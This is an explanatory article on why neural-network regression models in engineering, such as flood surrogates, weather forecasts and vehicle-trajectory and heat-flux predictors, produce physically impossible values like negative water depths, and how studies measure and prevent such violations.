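# Physically impossible predictions from neural-network regression in engineering, and how they are handled

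## What is a physically impossible prediction?

A physically impossible prediction is a value that the predicted quantity could never take. Engineers use regression networks, which are neural networks that output one or more numbers instead of a category, to predict physical quantities such as the depth of a flood, tomorrow's rainfall, or the power a wind turbine will deliver. Suppose one of these networks predicts the water depth in every cell of a flood map. It returns 0.42 m for a cell beside the river, 0.00 m for a cell on a hill, and −0.03 m for a car park between them. The value for the car park is physically impossible because depth is the distance from the ground up to the water's surface, which cannot be negative.

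The network starts from a list of numbers that describe the cell and its surroundings. These are its inputs: ground elevation, slope, rainfall, the level of the river, the depth a few minutes earlier. They pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The last layer usually leaves that function out and computes only

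ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ + b,

where the h's are the numbers arriving from the layer before, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The result, before any correction, is the raw output. It can be any number, positive or negative.

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps so as to reduce a loss, a single figure for how far the predictions lie from the right answers. The usual loss for regression is the mean squared error,

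L = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the true depth in example i and N is the number of examples. An error of 0.03 m on dry ground adds the same 0.0009 m² to the sum whether the prediction lies above zero or below it. Engineers fit the weights on one set of examples, the training data, and keep back another set, the test data, to see how the network performs on cases that played no part in the fitting.

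*A Geometry-Informed Neural Operator surrogate of LISFLOOD-FP* (Garofalo, Limardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a working network of this sort for Forlì, an Italian municipality that flooded badly in May 2023. The network is a surrogate, which means it reproduces the results of a slower physical simulation, here the hydraulic program LISFLOOD-FP. It divides the municipality into 659 polygons and takes 12 inputs for each. It has about 2.7 million weights, and was trained on 194 simulations and tested on simulations of 38 other historical events. Because most polygons are dry most of the time, training counts the squared error six times as heavily wherever the true or predicted depth exceeds 0.05 m. A 72-hour forecast takes 1.7 seconds instead of 55, with a typical depth error of 0.008 m on the test events.

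Each pass through the Forlì network covers 20 minutes. To reach 72 hours, the program runs the network 216 times, feeding the depths predicted in each pass into the next. This procedure is called a rollout. In each pass, the network outputs a change in depth, which the program adds to the current depth. The sum could be negative, so Garofalo and colleagues replace any negative sum with zero, a step missing from the network that returned −0.03 m for the car park.

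### Kinds of physical constraint

A physical constraint is a condition that every real value must meet. The simplest is a one-sided bound, such as d ≥ 0 for a depth d. Rainfall also cannot be negative. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a neural-network forecasting model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of AIFS frequently forecast negative rainfall.

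Other quantities have an upper limit as well as a lower one. A battery's state of charge lies between 0 and 100%. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) lists this among the conditions it collected from 212 studies of how machines age and fail. A wind turbine delivers between zero and its rated capacity, which was 1,500 kW for the two German turbines studied in *On Autoregressive Deep Learning Models for Day-Ahead Wind Power Forecasting* (Meisenbacher, Dado and colleagues, 2024). That upper limit is a property of the machine more than a law of nature, and it can depend on inputs such as wind speed. Turbines shut down in very strong wind, above 25 m/s in this case, so a forecast of 1,200 kW is plausible at 12 m/s but impossible at 27 m/s, even though it is within the turbine's range.

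Two outputs can also be impossible together even when each is possible alone. Convective rain, which comes from rising columns of warm, moist air, is part of total rain and so cannot exceed it. A forecast of 2 mm of total rain and 3 mm of convective rain is therefore impossible, but checking each number separately would miss the error. The earlier AIFS predicted the two quantities independently, and Moldovan and colleagues show a forecast map where convective rain exceeds total rain in many places.

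A balance ties together many outputs at once. For a flood map it reads

water stored at the end = water stored at the start + inflow and rain − outflow and losses,

where the stored water is the sum, over all cells, of depth times area. If the domain is closed, with no rain and no outlets, the total has to stay constant through the whole rollout. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FluxNet*, test surrogates against that condition and the bound on depth together. A balance can hold for the map as a whole and fail locally: 10 cm too much in one cell and 10 cm too little in an equal cell across town leave the total correct, though no water could have made the journey. For this reason the flood network *DUALFloodGNN* (2025) has one balance term for the entire catchment and another for each node of its map.

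The last kind is a required direction of response. If the river level rises and every other input stays the same, the predicted depth in a cell beside the river should not fall. In symbols, f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ ≥ x, where x is the river level and f is the network. A violation shows up only when two predictions are compared. Depths of 0.50 m and 0.45 m are each possible, but the network breaks the rule if it predicts the smaller depth for the higher river level. Some directions are also fixed in time or space, since wear in a bearing does not undo itself and water does not run uphill. D'Costa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction*, warn that flood networks fitted only to squared error can predict water that runs uphill or appears from nowhere.

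These constraints differ in what an engineer needs to check them. Checking a fixed bound takes only one output, and checking an order takes two outputs from the same forecast. Checking a balance takes every cell and the flows across the edge of the map, and checking a direction of response takes at least two runs of the network with different inputs. A flood map with no negative depths may still fail all the other checks.

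### Impossible, unlikely, or negative by convention

An unlikely prediction can still be physically possible. A prediction of 6 m of water in a city street is probably wrong, but no physical law rules it out, and a flood model must be able to predict such a depth in case a levee breaks. The −0.03 m predicted for the car park is much closer to ordinary values, but it is impossible because water depth cannot be negative.

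People who check measurements make the same distinction with two sets of limits. The Baseline Surface Radiation Network (BSRN) is a worldwide group of stations that measure sunlight and heat radiation at the ground. Long and Dutton's *BSRN Global Network recommended QC tests, V2.0* sets "physically possible" limits for its data and, inside them, tighter "extremely rare" ones. With the sun directly overhead, the formulas give upper limits for total sunlight of roughly 2,140 W/m² (physically possible) and 1,680 W/m² (extremely rare). The tighter limits depend on climate, unlike the lower limit on water depth, which is the same everywhere. *Configuration of climatological limits for surface radiation measurement quality control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the tighter limits too loose at many stations and fitted separate ones for seven radiation regimes.

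Some negative values are physically possible. Elevation is height above or below an agreed reference level, the datum, and the bed of a river near the coast can lie at −1.2 m. If the water surface there is at −0.7 m, the depth is −0.7 − (−1.2) = 0.5 m. *Observation-Guided Neural Surrogate Learning for Scientific Simulation Emulation* (Mirhoseini, 2026) has to make this conversion before using data from a river gauge near Chicago for training. It adds the gauge reading to the elevation of the gauge's zero to get the water-surface elevation, then subtracts the ground elevation to get the depth. The depth has a minimum of zero because it is the only one of these quantities that cannot be negative.

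Whether a negative prediction is physically impossible depends on what the quantity represents. Flow and velocity can be negative because their sign indicates direction. In *DUALFloodGNN*, a negative flow between two nodes means that water is moving against the direction chosen as positive for that link, so forbidding negative values would rule out flow in that direction. The Forlì network predicts the change in depth over 20 minutes, which must also be allowed to go below zero because depth falls as a flood recedes.

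Instruments can also record slightly negative values of a quantity that cannot be negative. Sunlight at night is zero, but a pyranometer, the standard sensor for it, often reads slightly below zero because it loses heat to the colder night sky, according to Hukseflux's *What are pyranometer offsets?*, a note from a maker of these sensors. Long and Dutton therefore set the "physically possible" minimum for sunlight readings at −4 W/m² rather than zero. BSRN's *How to interprete the quality code diagrams* describes readings beyond the limits as highly suspect but not always wrong, since night-time values can drop below −4 W/m² in polar regions or when the temperature changes quickly. The checks on order also allow a margin. Diffuse sunlight, the part scattered by air and cloud, cannot exceed the total, yet the test accepts a ratio of diffuse to total of up to 1.05, or 1.10 when the sun is low.

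The limits on a sensor reading can differ from the limits on the quantity it measures. If a network learns from raw pyranometer data, which archives may keep unaltered to avoid distorting averages, a night-time output of −2 W/m² is impossible as an amount of sunlight but quite accurate as a forecast of the sensor reading. Anyone counting violations therefore has to decide beforehand whether the network is supposed to predict the sunlight or the reading.

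### Measuring violations

For a depth prediction d, the violation is v = max(0, −d), which is zero if the depth is possible and otherwise the distance below zero. For any other inequality, written as g ≤ 0, the violation is v = max(0, g). The violation rate of a set of predictions is the share with v greater than zero, and the violation size is the average v over that share.

Neither figure will do by itself. Take two invented networks that each predict 10,000 cells:

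| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a negative depth | 500 | 5 |
| Depth in each of those cells | −0.004 m | −0.40 m |
| Violation rate | 5% | 0.05% |
| Violation size | 0.004 m | 0.40 m |
| Average violation over all cells | 0.0002 m | 0.0002 m |

Network A's violation rate is a hundred times Network B's, but Network B's violations are larger. Network A's negative depths are a few millimetres, well within the 0.05 m threshold below which Garofalo and colleagues treat a polygon as dry. A depth of −0.40 m suggests that Network B has failed outright in those five cells. The bottom row replaces the rate and size with a single number. *DAE-HardNet* (2025), a method for enforcing physical equations on a network, includes a measure of this type, which averages violations over all predictions, including those that break nothing. For one constraint, this average equals the rate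 multiplied by the size, so many trivial violations can give the same value as a few gross ones.

Real networks differ in both how often they make impossible predictions and how large the violations are. Lan and colleagues ran two standard designs on a benchmark for shallow flowing water, with rollouts twice as long as those in training. One predicted negative depths at 3.15% of all points and times, with a mean size of 0.14 in the benchmark's units, and the other at 0.80%, with a mean size of 0.0029. The rates differ by a factor of four but the sizes by a factor of nearly fifty, so the rates alone would greatly understate the gap. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Dynamics Enforcer*, also report the rate and size of violations for predicted trajectories. They report both separately from prediction error, because a trajectory can stay close to the true path while demanding more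 than a vehicle's steering or engine can deliver.

A rate also depends on what one counts. If every map from Network B contains five bad cells, 0.05% of its cells are impossible but 100% of its maps contain an impossible value. In the street-scale data of D'Costa and colleagues, about 95% of the cells are dry, so a rate over all cells can differ greatly from a rate over the wet ones. Checks on balances need a tolerance, because computer arithmetic rounds and two large sums almost never agree to the last digit. Lan and colleagues treat a relative drift of about one part in a hundred million as exact for practical purposes. No convention settles these choices. Braun and colleagues found that studies in their field often claim physical consistency but have no common metric for it, so most of the claims cannot be compared.

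To reduce violations, engineers can add a soft constraint, a term in the training loss that penalises violations without ruling them out. Or they can impose a hard constraint, which the form of the model or a correction step guarantees for every input. For example, the Forlì network replaces negative sums with zero, so it cannot predict a negative depth.

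## Why does a network trained on valid measurements predict a negative depth?

If every depth in the training data is zero or more, the network that minimises squared error should in theory never predict a negative depth. For any set of inputs, the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the average of the true depths that occur with those inputs, and an average of non-negative numbers cannot be negative. Real networks only approximate that average, because they have a limited number of weights and learn from a limited number of examples. They predict a negative depth when the approximation error takes the prediction below zero. Some features of a network allow predictions below zero, and others make errors larger or more frequent where the true depth is close to zero.

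### A last layer without limits

A linear last layer outputs a weighted sum, which has no lower limit and so can be negative. A random forest, another common regression method, averages depths from its training data, so it cannot predict a depth below the smallest of them.

Engineers often choose a linear last layer because another output needs it. Song, Shen and Liu (2021), in *Surrogate Model for Shallow Water Equations Solvers with Deep Learning*, trained a network to reproduce simulated flow around bridge piers. For any point in the channel, it outputs the depth and the velocities along and across the channel. The velocities can be negative because water can pass a pier on either side, so the last layer is linear "to accommodate negative output values". The same layer produces the depth, so the predicted depth has no lower limit. This probably did no harm around the piers, since the water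 at the channel's outlet was 2 m deep and only a very large error could have made the predicted depth negative. If a network that maps floods had the same last layer, even a small error could produce a negative depth on dry ground, where the true depth is zero.

Squared error does not make up for the missing limit, and it can be lower for an impossible prediction than for a possible one. If the true depth is 0.02 m, a prediction of −0.01 m has a squared error of 0.0009 m², while a prediction of 0.06 m has one of 0.0016 m², so the negative depth counts as the better prediction during training.

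Rescaling the outputs also moves the lower limit on depth away from zero. Engineers usually subtract the mean from each output and divide by the standard deviation before training, which helps the weights converge. If the mean depth is 0.10 m and the standard deviation is 0.25 m, the zero depth of dry ground becomes −0.4. The network then has to learn from examples alone that many values equal −0.4 and none are lower.

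### Ordinary error in shallow water

Even a good network makes errors, and where the water is shallow, a small error is enough to produce a negative depth. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a true depth d, the chance of a negative prediction is

P(d̂ < 0) = Φ(−d/σ),

where d̂ is the predicted depth and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With σ = 0.10 m and a true depth of 0.05 m, zero is half a standard deviation below the true value, and Φ(−0.5) is 0.31. The network predicts a negative depth 31% of the time. At a true depth of 0.50 m, zero is five standard deviations away, and the chance falls to about 3 in 10 million.

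A σ of 0.10 m is large for a current flood network. *A Deep U-Net Framework for Flood Hazard Mapping Using Hydraulic Simulations* (2026) reports a root-mean-square error of 0.037 m for the best of three methods tested on the Wupper catchment in Germany. The table uses both figures for σ.

| True depth | Chance of a negative prediction, σ = 0.10 m | Chance of a negative prediction, σ = 0.037 m |
|---|---|---|
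| 0 m | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 m | 42% | 29% |
| 0.05 m | 31% | 9% |
| 0.10 m | 16% | 0.3% |
| 0.20 m | 2% | almost 0 |
| 0.50 m | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The more accurate network is much less likely to predict a negative depth where the water is 0.10 m deep, but no less likely to do so on dry ground. If errors are as likely to be negative as positive, half the predictions for a dry cell fall below zero however small σ is, although a smaller σ brings them closer to zero.

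Real errors tend to be tiny on a hill that never floods and larger near the edge of the water, so a single σ for the whole map overstates the risk of a negative prediction in some places and understates it in others. Errors also vary between storms. The Forlì network's typical error was 0.008 m, but Garofalo and colleagues report 0.054 m for the hardest test event, the flood of September 2024. With σ = 0.054 m and nothing to correct the output, the network would predict a negative depth 18% of the time where the true depth is 0.05 m.

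### The corner at the waterline

The water depth in a flooded field falls steadily to zero at the waterline and stays at exactly zero on the dry land beyond. A graph of depth against distance has a sharp corner at the waterline, which a smooth curve cannot follow exactly.

A small calculation shows what happens instead. Take 100 m of flooded ground, 1 m deep at the far end, and 100 m of dry ground. Let x be the distance from the waterline in hundreds of metres, positive on the flooded side, so that the true depth is max(0, x) metres. Of all quadratic curves, the one with the smallest mean squared error over the 200 m is

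d̂(x) = 3/32 + x/2 + 15x²/32.

This curve gives a depth of 0.09 m at the waterline, where the true depth is zero. On the dry side it keeps falling, drops below zero 24 m from the waterline, reaches its minimum of −0.04 m at about 53 m, and rises above zero again at 82 m. The data contain no negative depths, but the curve has to slope downwards through the flooded part to fit the depths there, and it cannot level off quickly enough on the dry side.

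A neural network is far more flexible than a quadratic, but it can make the same error. Many networks use the non-linear function max(0, x), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, and a single ReLU could reproduce this example perfectly. But on a real flood map the waterline moves with every storm, so the network has to put the corner in the right place for every combination of rainfall, river level and terrain. Where the corner is slightly off, the prediction can dip below zero.

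Flood networks do smooth out detail of this kind. Mercier, Lapeyre and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Operational GNN-Based Multimesh Surrogate for Fast Flood Forecasting*, trained networks on simulated floods of the Têt, a river in southern France. On a test flood, two of the networks produced maps that were smoother and less broken up than the original simulation's map. The maps were compared only on which cells were flooded to at least 30 cm, so the comparison cannot show whether any predicted depths were negative.

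Many zeros in the training data make the problem worse when the other values are much larger. An error of 0.30 m in deep water adds as much to the squared error as a hundred errors of 0.03 m on dry ground. Minimizing the squared error can therefore produce slightly negative depths in many dry cells if this improves the fit in a few deep ones.

The weights that engineers add to the loss can further favor negative predictions. The Forlì network's sixfold weight on wet polygons is partly meant to discourage false water on dry ground, so it also applies where only the predicted depth exceeds 0.05 m. If the network's output would bring the depth of a polygon that stays dry to +0.06 m, the error counts six times. If the output would bring the depth to −0.06 m, the program replaces it with zero, the polygon still counts as dry, and the error counts only once. The loss therefore penalizes this error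 below zero less than the equal error above it. This is harmless at Forlì, where the replacement with zero is part of the model, but it would cause harm in a network that used the same weights without that step.

### Inputs outside the training range

A network can also predict a negative depth by extending a trend beyond its training data. A ReLU network consists of straight pieces joined at corners, and beyond the last corner its prediction continues in a straight line. Suppose all the training cells lie within 500 m of a river, and the depth falls from 1.2 m at the bank to 0.2 m at 500 m. The network may learn a slope of −0.2 m per 100 m. If that slope continues, it will predict a depth of −0.2 m for a cell 700 m from the river. The true depth levels off at zero, but the training data contain no examples of this.

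A combination of inputs can be new to the network even when each input is within its usual range. The training storms may include heavy rain and low river levels but never both at once. To find such combinations, engineers can compute the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training example.

*Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) compared new cases with the training data for networks that predict critical heat flux, the heat flow per square metre at which boiling water stops cooling a hot surface effectively. A reactor has to stay below this level to protect its fuel. The networks were trained on 24,320 measurements in single heated tubes, then applied to bundles of rods like those in a reactor. About 67% of the bundle cases were within the training range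 for every input separately, but only 48.7% were inside the convex hull of the training data for the networks that use local conditions alone. A third of the bundle cases had a larger diameter than any in the training data. The diameters were also defined differently, since a tube's diameter is its actual width, while a bundle's is calculated from the space between the rods.

The median error of the plain network using local conditions was about 8% in tubes and 20% in bundles, although part of the increase came from the simulated flow conditions used as its inputs. The 20% error was still lower than the 23% of a standard lookup table, and the study mentions no negative predictions. Extrapolation makes large errors more likely, but an error produces an impossible value only if it is in the direction of the physical limit and larger than the distance between the true value and that limit.

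A random test set can almost entirely hide negative predictions caused by extrapolation. In *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), only 66 of 2,458 randomly chosen test measurements fell outside the convex hull of the training data. A network that gives no negative values in such a test has barely been tested on new conditions.

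One engineer's experience fits this pattern. In *How to avoid getting negative values when training a neural network?*, a question on a forum for MATLAB users, Mostafa describes a network with five inputs and three outputs. It sometimes predicted negative values whatever its design, even though all 100,000 training examples were positive. Mostafa later traced the problem to new data that were noisier than the training and test data, and solved it by adding artificial noise to the training examples. The thread includes no measurements to support this diagnosis.

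### Adding a change or a correction to a base value

Many networks predict a change or a correction, which a program then adds to a base value:

prediction = base value + network output.

The sum is negative whenever the network predicts a loss larger than the base value, and this limit varies between cells and over time. If a cell holds 0.02 m of water and is about to lose 0.01 m, but the network predicts a loss of 0.03 m, the new depth is −0.01 m. A loss of 0.03 m is an ordinary value, and it would leave a positive depth in a cell with more than 0.03 m of water.

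Engineers accept this risk because changes can be easier to predict accurately than whole values. *Physics-Informed Learning of Aerosol Microphysics* (Harder, Watson-Parris and colleagues, 2022) describes a surrogate for the part of a climate model that tracks tiny particles in the air. The masses and numbers of particles change very little over one 450-second step compared with their totals, so the network predicts the changes wherever possible. Most changes are zero or nearly zero and a few are very large, the same difficult mixture as on a flood map. When the predicted changes were added to the current values, 13.4% of the results were negative.

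Many flood networks, including the one for Forlì, have the same form. Mercier and colleagues also add predicted changes to the depth and two velocities every 30 minutes, but they describe no step to keep the depth from going negative.

Mirhoseini's network starts from a coarse flood map instead of the previous depth. For each cell, it multiplies a correction by a mask, adds the result to the map's value, and passes the sum through a function that cannot return a negative value. The mask is a number that is high in and around the predicted flood and shrinks towards zero on clearly dry land. This keeps stray corrections small far from the water, but offers less protection along the edge of the flood, where the mask is high and the water is shallow.

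In nuclear engineering, the base value often comes from an older formula. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (Furlong, Salko and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of these hybrid models, in which a formula or lookup table gives a first estimate and a network predicts the correction to add. The sum can be negative even though critical heat flux cannot. Suppose the formula gives 300 kW/m² where the true value is 100. The right correction is −200, but if the network predicts −320, the total is −20 kW/m². That error of 120 kW/m² is small compared with the range of the tube measurements, 50 to 16,339 kW/m².

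None of these studies reports a negative total from a hybrid model, and their error figures can often rule one out. If the true value is positive, a negative prediction must be wrong by more than 100%, so a largest error below 100% means every prediction was positive. In *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six hybrid models, each trained once on 7,350 measurements and once on only nine. The largest error of any hybrid was 96.69%, so none of them predicted a negative value. The 2026 models had largest errors between 294% and 395% on tube measurements, so this check can't show whether any of their predictions were negative.

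The negative values in this work came from the Biasi correlation, a formula from 1967. In the 2025 deployment study, it gave several negative heat fluxes for a set of 224 experiments, and the reactor program set them to zero. The hybrid model built on that formula was never wrong by more than 18.33% on the same experiments, so all its totals were positive. A correction can therefore fix a bad base value, although it can also make a good one worse. The results in the paper on the six hybrids support its conclusion that the approach "reduces the potential for non-physical outputs". They do not guarantee positive totals, because the sum of a base value and a correction can still be negative.

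### Errors that build up in a rollout

Small errors can add up over a rollout. If the Forlì network's predictions were 0.0002 m too low in each of its 216 passes, the predicted depth for a dry polygon would end at about −0.04 m unless something corrected the error. Random errors grow more slowly because they partly cancel out. If they were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.002 m per pass, the total error would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 m after 216 passes.

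In a real rollout, however, one error can lead to another. Once the network predicts a negative depth, that depth becomes an input to the next pass. If the training data contain only valid depths, this input is outside the training range, and the network may make an even larger error. The error can also spread to neighbouring cells, because the network uses the depth in one cell to predict the change in others.

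Engineers reduce this drift by training the network on its own predictions. Garofalo and colleagues started with single passes and worked up to sequences of 32. They also added noise to the input depths so that the network could learn to recover from small errors. On the test events, the typical error in floodwater volume stayed within 1% of the peak volume for about 42 hours and grew to about 4% by the end. The predicted volume was slightly too high, so drift does not always push predictions downwards.

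Mercier and colleagues compared networks with and without this kind of training on 16 held-out floods. The training reduced errors in depth and velocity at every forecast time. In their best design, it also improved the map of areas flooded to at least 30 cm but slightly worsened the map of areas flooded to at least 5 cm. The training helped most in the main body of the flood and least at its shallow edge, where a negative depth is most likely.

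### Impossible values in the training data

All these causes can produce negative depths even when the training data are valid. Sometimes the data have faults that aren't obvious, and a network that fits the data well will reproduce them.

In *The Physics Constraint Paradox*, Ray (2025) found such a fault in a program that generates training data for optics. The program calculates what shares of light a grating coupler, a small ridged structure that passes light into or out of a chip, reflects, transmits and absorbs at 100 wavelengths. Each share must be at least zero, and the three must add up to 1. To imitate real measurements, the program adds random noise to the reflected and transmitted shares, then adjusts the three shares so that they add up to 1 again. If noise raises the reflected share to 0.21 and the transmitted share to 0.80, those two add up to 1.01, so the absorbed share has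 to be −0.01.

About 0.55% of the absorption values were negative, or roughly 5,500 of the million values in 10,000 spectra. Ray also ran one version of the program without the noise and another without the adjustment, and neither produced any negative values. The program's validity check passed every spectrum because it tested only whether the three shares added up to 1 on average across the wavelengths, which they did even where one of them was negative. Ray did not train a network to predict absorption, so the study does not show how many of the negative values a network would reproduce.

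Flood data can contain negative depths when an engineer calculates depth by subtracting the height of the ground from the height of the water surface, because an error in either height carries over into the depth. The laser survey used for the Forlì terrain has a nominal vertical accuracy of 8 cm. If the water surface is at 12.30 m and the ground is at 12.27 m, the true depth is 0.03 m. If the survey puts the ground 8 cm too high, at 12.35 m, the calculated depth is −0.05 m. The Forlì network's training data does not have this problem because its depths come directly from a simulation.

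Some faults in the data can be found before training. Inlet subcooling measures how far the incoming water is below its boiling point, and it was negative in 258 entries of the tube measurements of critical heat flux. Furlong and colleagues removed these entries because they could be physically inconsistent. Finding such entries requires checking individual values, because an average can look normal even when some of the values behind it are impossible.

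### What more training data can change

More data can greatly reduce ordinary error. In the study of six hybrids, the mean error of a network without a base formula fell from 35.42% with nine training measurements to 1.947% with 7,350. For a flood map, data from more storms would also help the network place the waterline and would fill gaps in the range of its training inputs.

Training brings negative depths closer to zero and often makes them rarer, but it does not give the last layer a lower limit, so the network can still predict them. On dry ground, a more accurate network can predict smaller negative depths in as many cells as before. The network must still extrapolate for a storm larger than any in the training data, and more data from a faulty generator will contain the same share of impossible values.

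## How often does this happen in engineering, and what harm does it do?

In three studies that counted physically impossible predictions, the violation rate ranged from 0.5% to almost 14%. The rate was highest in the aerosol surrogate of Harder and colleagues, where 13.4% of predictions were negative, and in networks that forecast vehicle movement, where 13.8% of predicted steps broke a limit. The harm depends on how the prediction is used. A depth of −0.03 m on a printed map will mislead almost nobody, but the same value can ruin a calculation that divides by depth.

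### Measured violation rates

Yu and colleagues trained their vehicle networks on drone recordings of German road intersections. Each network uses two seconds of a vehicle's movement to predict its position, heading and speed over the next three seconds, in 15 steps of 0.2 s. Each such stretch of recording is called a window. A step counts as a violation if it breaks a limit on heading, or if the speed is outside 0 to 22 m/s, the steering angle exceeds 0.5 radians (29°) to either side, or the acceleration is outside −8 to 4 m/s².

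Lan and colleagues tested two standard designs, a ResNet and a Fourier neural operator (FNO). The ResNet combines each grid point with its neighbours, layer by layer, while the FNO breaks the whole field down into waves. The team ran both on the shallow-water benchmark and on predicting the density of cars on a ring road, where 0 means an empty road and 1 means no room for another car.

The table gives the rates for raw outputs.

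| Field | Network | Constraint | Violation rate | Counted over | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols in a climate model | Surrogate | Mass or particle number at least 0 | 13.4% | All predicted values | Harder and colleagues, 2022 |
| Vehicle movement | Three designs | Limits on heading, speed, steering and acceleration | 13.8% | Time steps in all 54,465 test windows | Yu and colleagues, 2026 |
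| Vehicle movement | Three designs | The same limits | 5.0% | Time steps in the 6,681 windows with a moving vehicle | Yu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Shallow water | ResNet | Depth at least 0 | 3.15% | All grid points and times | Lan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Shallow water | FNO | Depth at least 0 | 0.80% | All grid points and times | Lan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Road traffic | ResNet | Density at least 0 | 2.33% | All grid points and times | Lan and colleagues, 2026 |
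| Road traffic | ResNet | Density at most 1 | 0.78% | All grid points and times | Lan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Road traffic | FNO | Density at least 0 | 1.36% | All grid points and times | Lan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Road traffic | FNO | Density at most 1 | 0.50% | All grid points and times | Lan and colleagues, 2026 |

The two vehicle rates come from the same 15 trained networks. Yu and colleagues trained them only on vehicles that moved more than 0.5 m during the three-second forecast, and in test windows of that kind 5.0% of steps broke a limit. The two published rates imply that about 15% of steps broke a limit in the other 47,784 test windows, where the vehicles stood still or hardly moved. Two causes that also affected the flood map probably contribute. A stationary vehicle is outside the training range, and its true speed of zero is exactly at the lower limit, like the water depth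 on dry ground, so any downward error gives a negative speed.

For moving vehicles, most violations involved steering, which the networks do not predict. Yu and colleagues calculated the steering angle δ from successive predictions:

tan δ = L Δθ / (v Δt),

where L is the distance between the axles (2.7 m), Δθ is the change in heading in radians, v is the average speed and Δt is the time step of 0.2 s. If the heading changes by 0.1 radians (about 6°) in one step, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs a steering angle of 0.13 radians, which is possible. At 1 m/s it needs 0.93 radians, almost twice the limit.

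Some of these violations are physically possible. Yu and colleagues set the limits by hand at values they considered reasonable, and a car can drive faster than 22 m/s. Real moving vehicles broke the limits in 0.47% of recorded steps, but the networks' rate was 5.0%, more than ten times as high.

The rate also varied between trained networks, from 2.3% to 6.9% for moving vehicles. Part of this variation came from the design, as one of the three designs averaged 3.6% and the other two averaged 5.7% and 5.8%. Networks of the same design also differed because each started training from different random weights, so the rate measured on a single network is only a rough estimate of the average for its design.

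The water and traffic rates are averages over five trained networks of each design. Negative depths and densities appeared even though Lan and colleagues had trained the networks on their own predictions to limit drift. The traffic violations were small, averaging less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rates of densities below 0 and above 1 add up to 3.1% for the ResNet and 1.9% for the FNO.

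### Why these rates have no meaningful average

The average of one rate from each study is 10.1% using the rates for aerosols, all vehicles and the ResNet's water depths. It falls to 6.4% using the rates for moving vehicles and the FNO's water depths in place of the last two, but neither average describes a real system.

One reason is that the studies use different denominators. Harder and colleagues count predicted values, and Lan and colleagues count grid points at each time. Yu and colleagues count time steps, and a step that breaks several limits counts once. Counting forecasts instead of steps would change the vehicle rate, just as counting maps instead of cells would change a rate for maps. Each forecast has 15 steps, so if 5.0% of steps break a limit, between 5.0% and 76% of forecasts could contain a violation, depending on how the violations cluster.

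The rates also depend on how many cases lie close to a limit, as the stationary vehicles show. The shallow-water benchmark has dry areas, but water that leaves one side of its grid re-enters on the opposite side. A real town has streets, levees and a different share of dry ground, so the same network design could make impossible predictions much more or less often there.

Some studies correct the predictions before scoring them. Garofalo and colleagues score the Forlì network after replacing negative depths with zero, so its violation rate is zero by construction. Some of their scores include a second correction. For each polygon they subtract a base level b, the peak depth in its mildest training simulation, and keep only

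a = max(d − b, 0).

If a network without the first correction predicted −0.40 m, this formula would turn the value into zero before anyone measured the error.

Other studies report average errors and the extent of the flood. Mercier and colleagues give the mean absolute error in depth for their networks of the Têt, together with the critical success index,

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

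A hit is a cell that is flooded in both the prediction and the original simulation. The index is calculated twice, with thresholds of 5 cm and 30 cm. If a dry cell has a predicted depth of −0.03 m, or even −3 m, it is not a hit, a miss or a false alarm, so it has no effect on the index. The mean absolute error includes such a cell but, like the squared error, ignores the sign. If one network predicts +0.01 m in every dry cell and another predicts −0.01 m, and they agree everywhere else, they have the same mean absolute error and the same index, even though only the second breaks the constraint in the dry cells, and it does so in all of them.

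The studies that do count violations may not be typical either. All three test ways of preventing impossible predictions, so the researchers had a reason to choose problems where uncorrected networks often make them.

### What scour studies report

Bridge engineers face a similar problem with scour, the hole that flowing water digs in a riverbed around a pier or other structure. Scour depth is measured down from the original bed, so it cannot be negative. *Interpretable machine learning for bridge-pier scour prediction and flood resilience* (2026) cites an estimate that scour during floods accounts for about 60% of bridge collapses in the United States. It also cites a survey of more than 500 failures between 1989 and 2000 that attributes only 48% to flooding of any kind. Scour is a leading cause of collapse by either figure, and engineers increasingly use machine learning to predict it.

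Alam, Raza and Muzzammil (2025), in *Efficacy of Artificial Neural Network and Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System Models*, trained three kinds of neural network to predict scour at submerged weirs (low barriers built across a river and covered by water). They had 217 laboratory measurements and kept back 20% for validation. Their text does not mention negative predictions or any step to prevent them. They judged the networks by correlation with the measurements, mean percentage error, mean absolute deviation and root-mean-square error, none of which would show whether any prediction was negative.

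Negative predictions were probably rare in that study. The networks predict scour depth divided by the downstream water depth, and the measured ratios range from 0.133 to 1.506. One network, a radial basis function network, can predict negative ratios because it adds up bell-shaped functions whose weights can be negative. Its typical validation error was 0.131. If its errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a negative prediction is about 15% at the smallest measured ratio and practically zero at the average of 0.612. Another network predicts a weighted average of training values, so it cannot predict less than 0.133. The network that Alam and colleagues rate best has a bounded output activation, but they do not say how they scaled the data, so it is unclear whether its lower limit is above zero.

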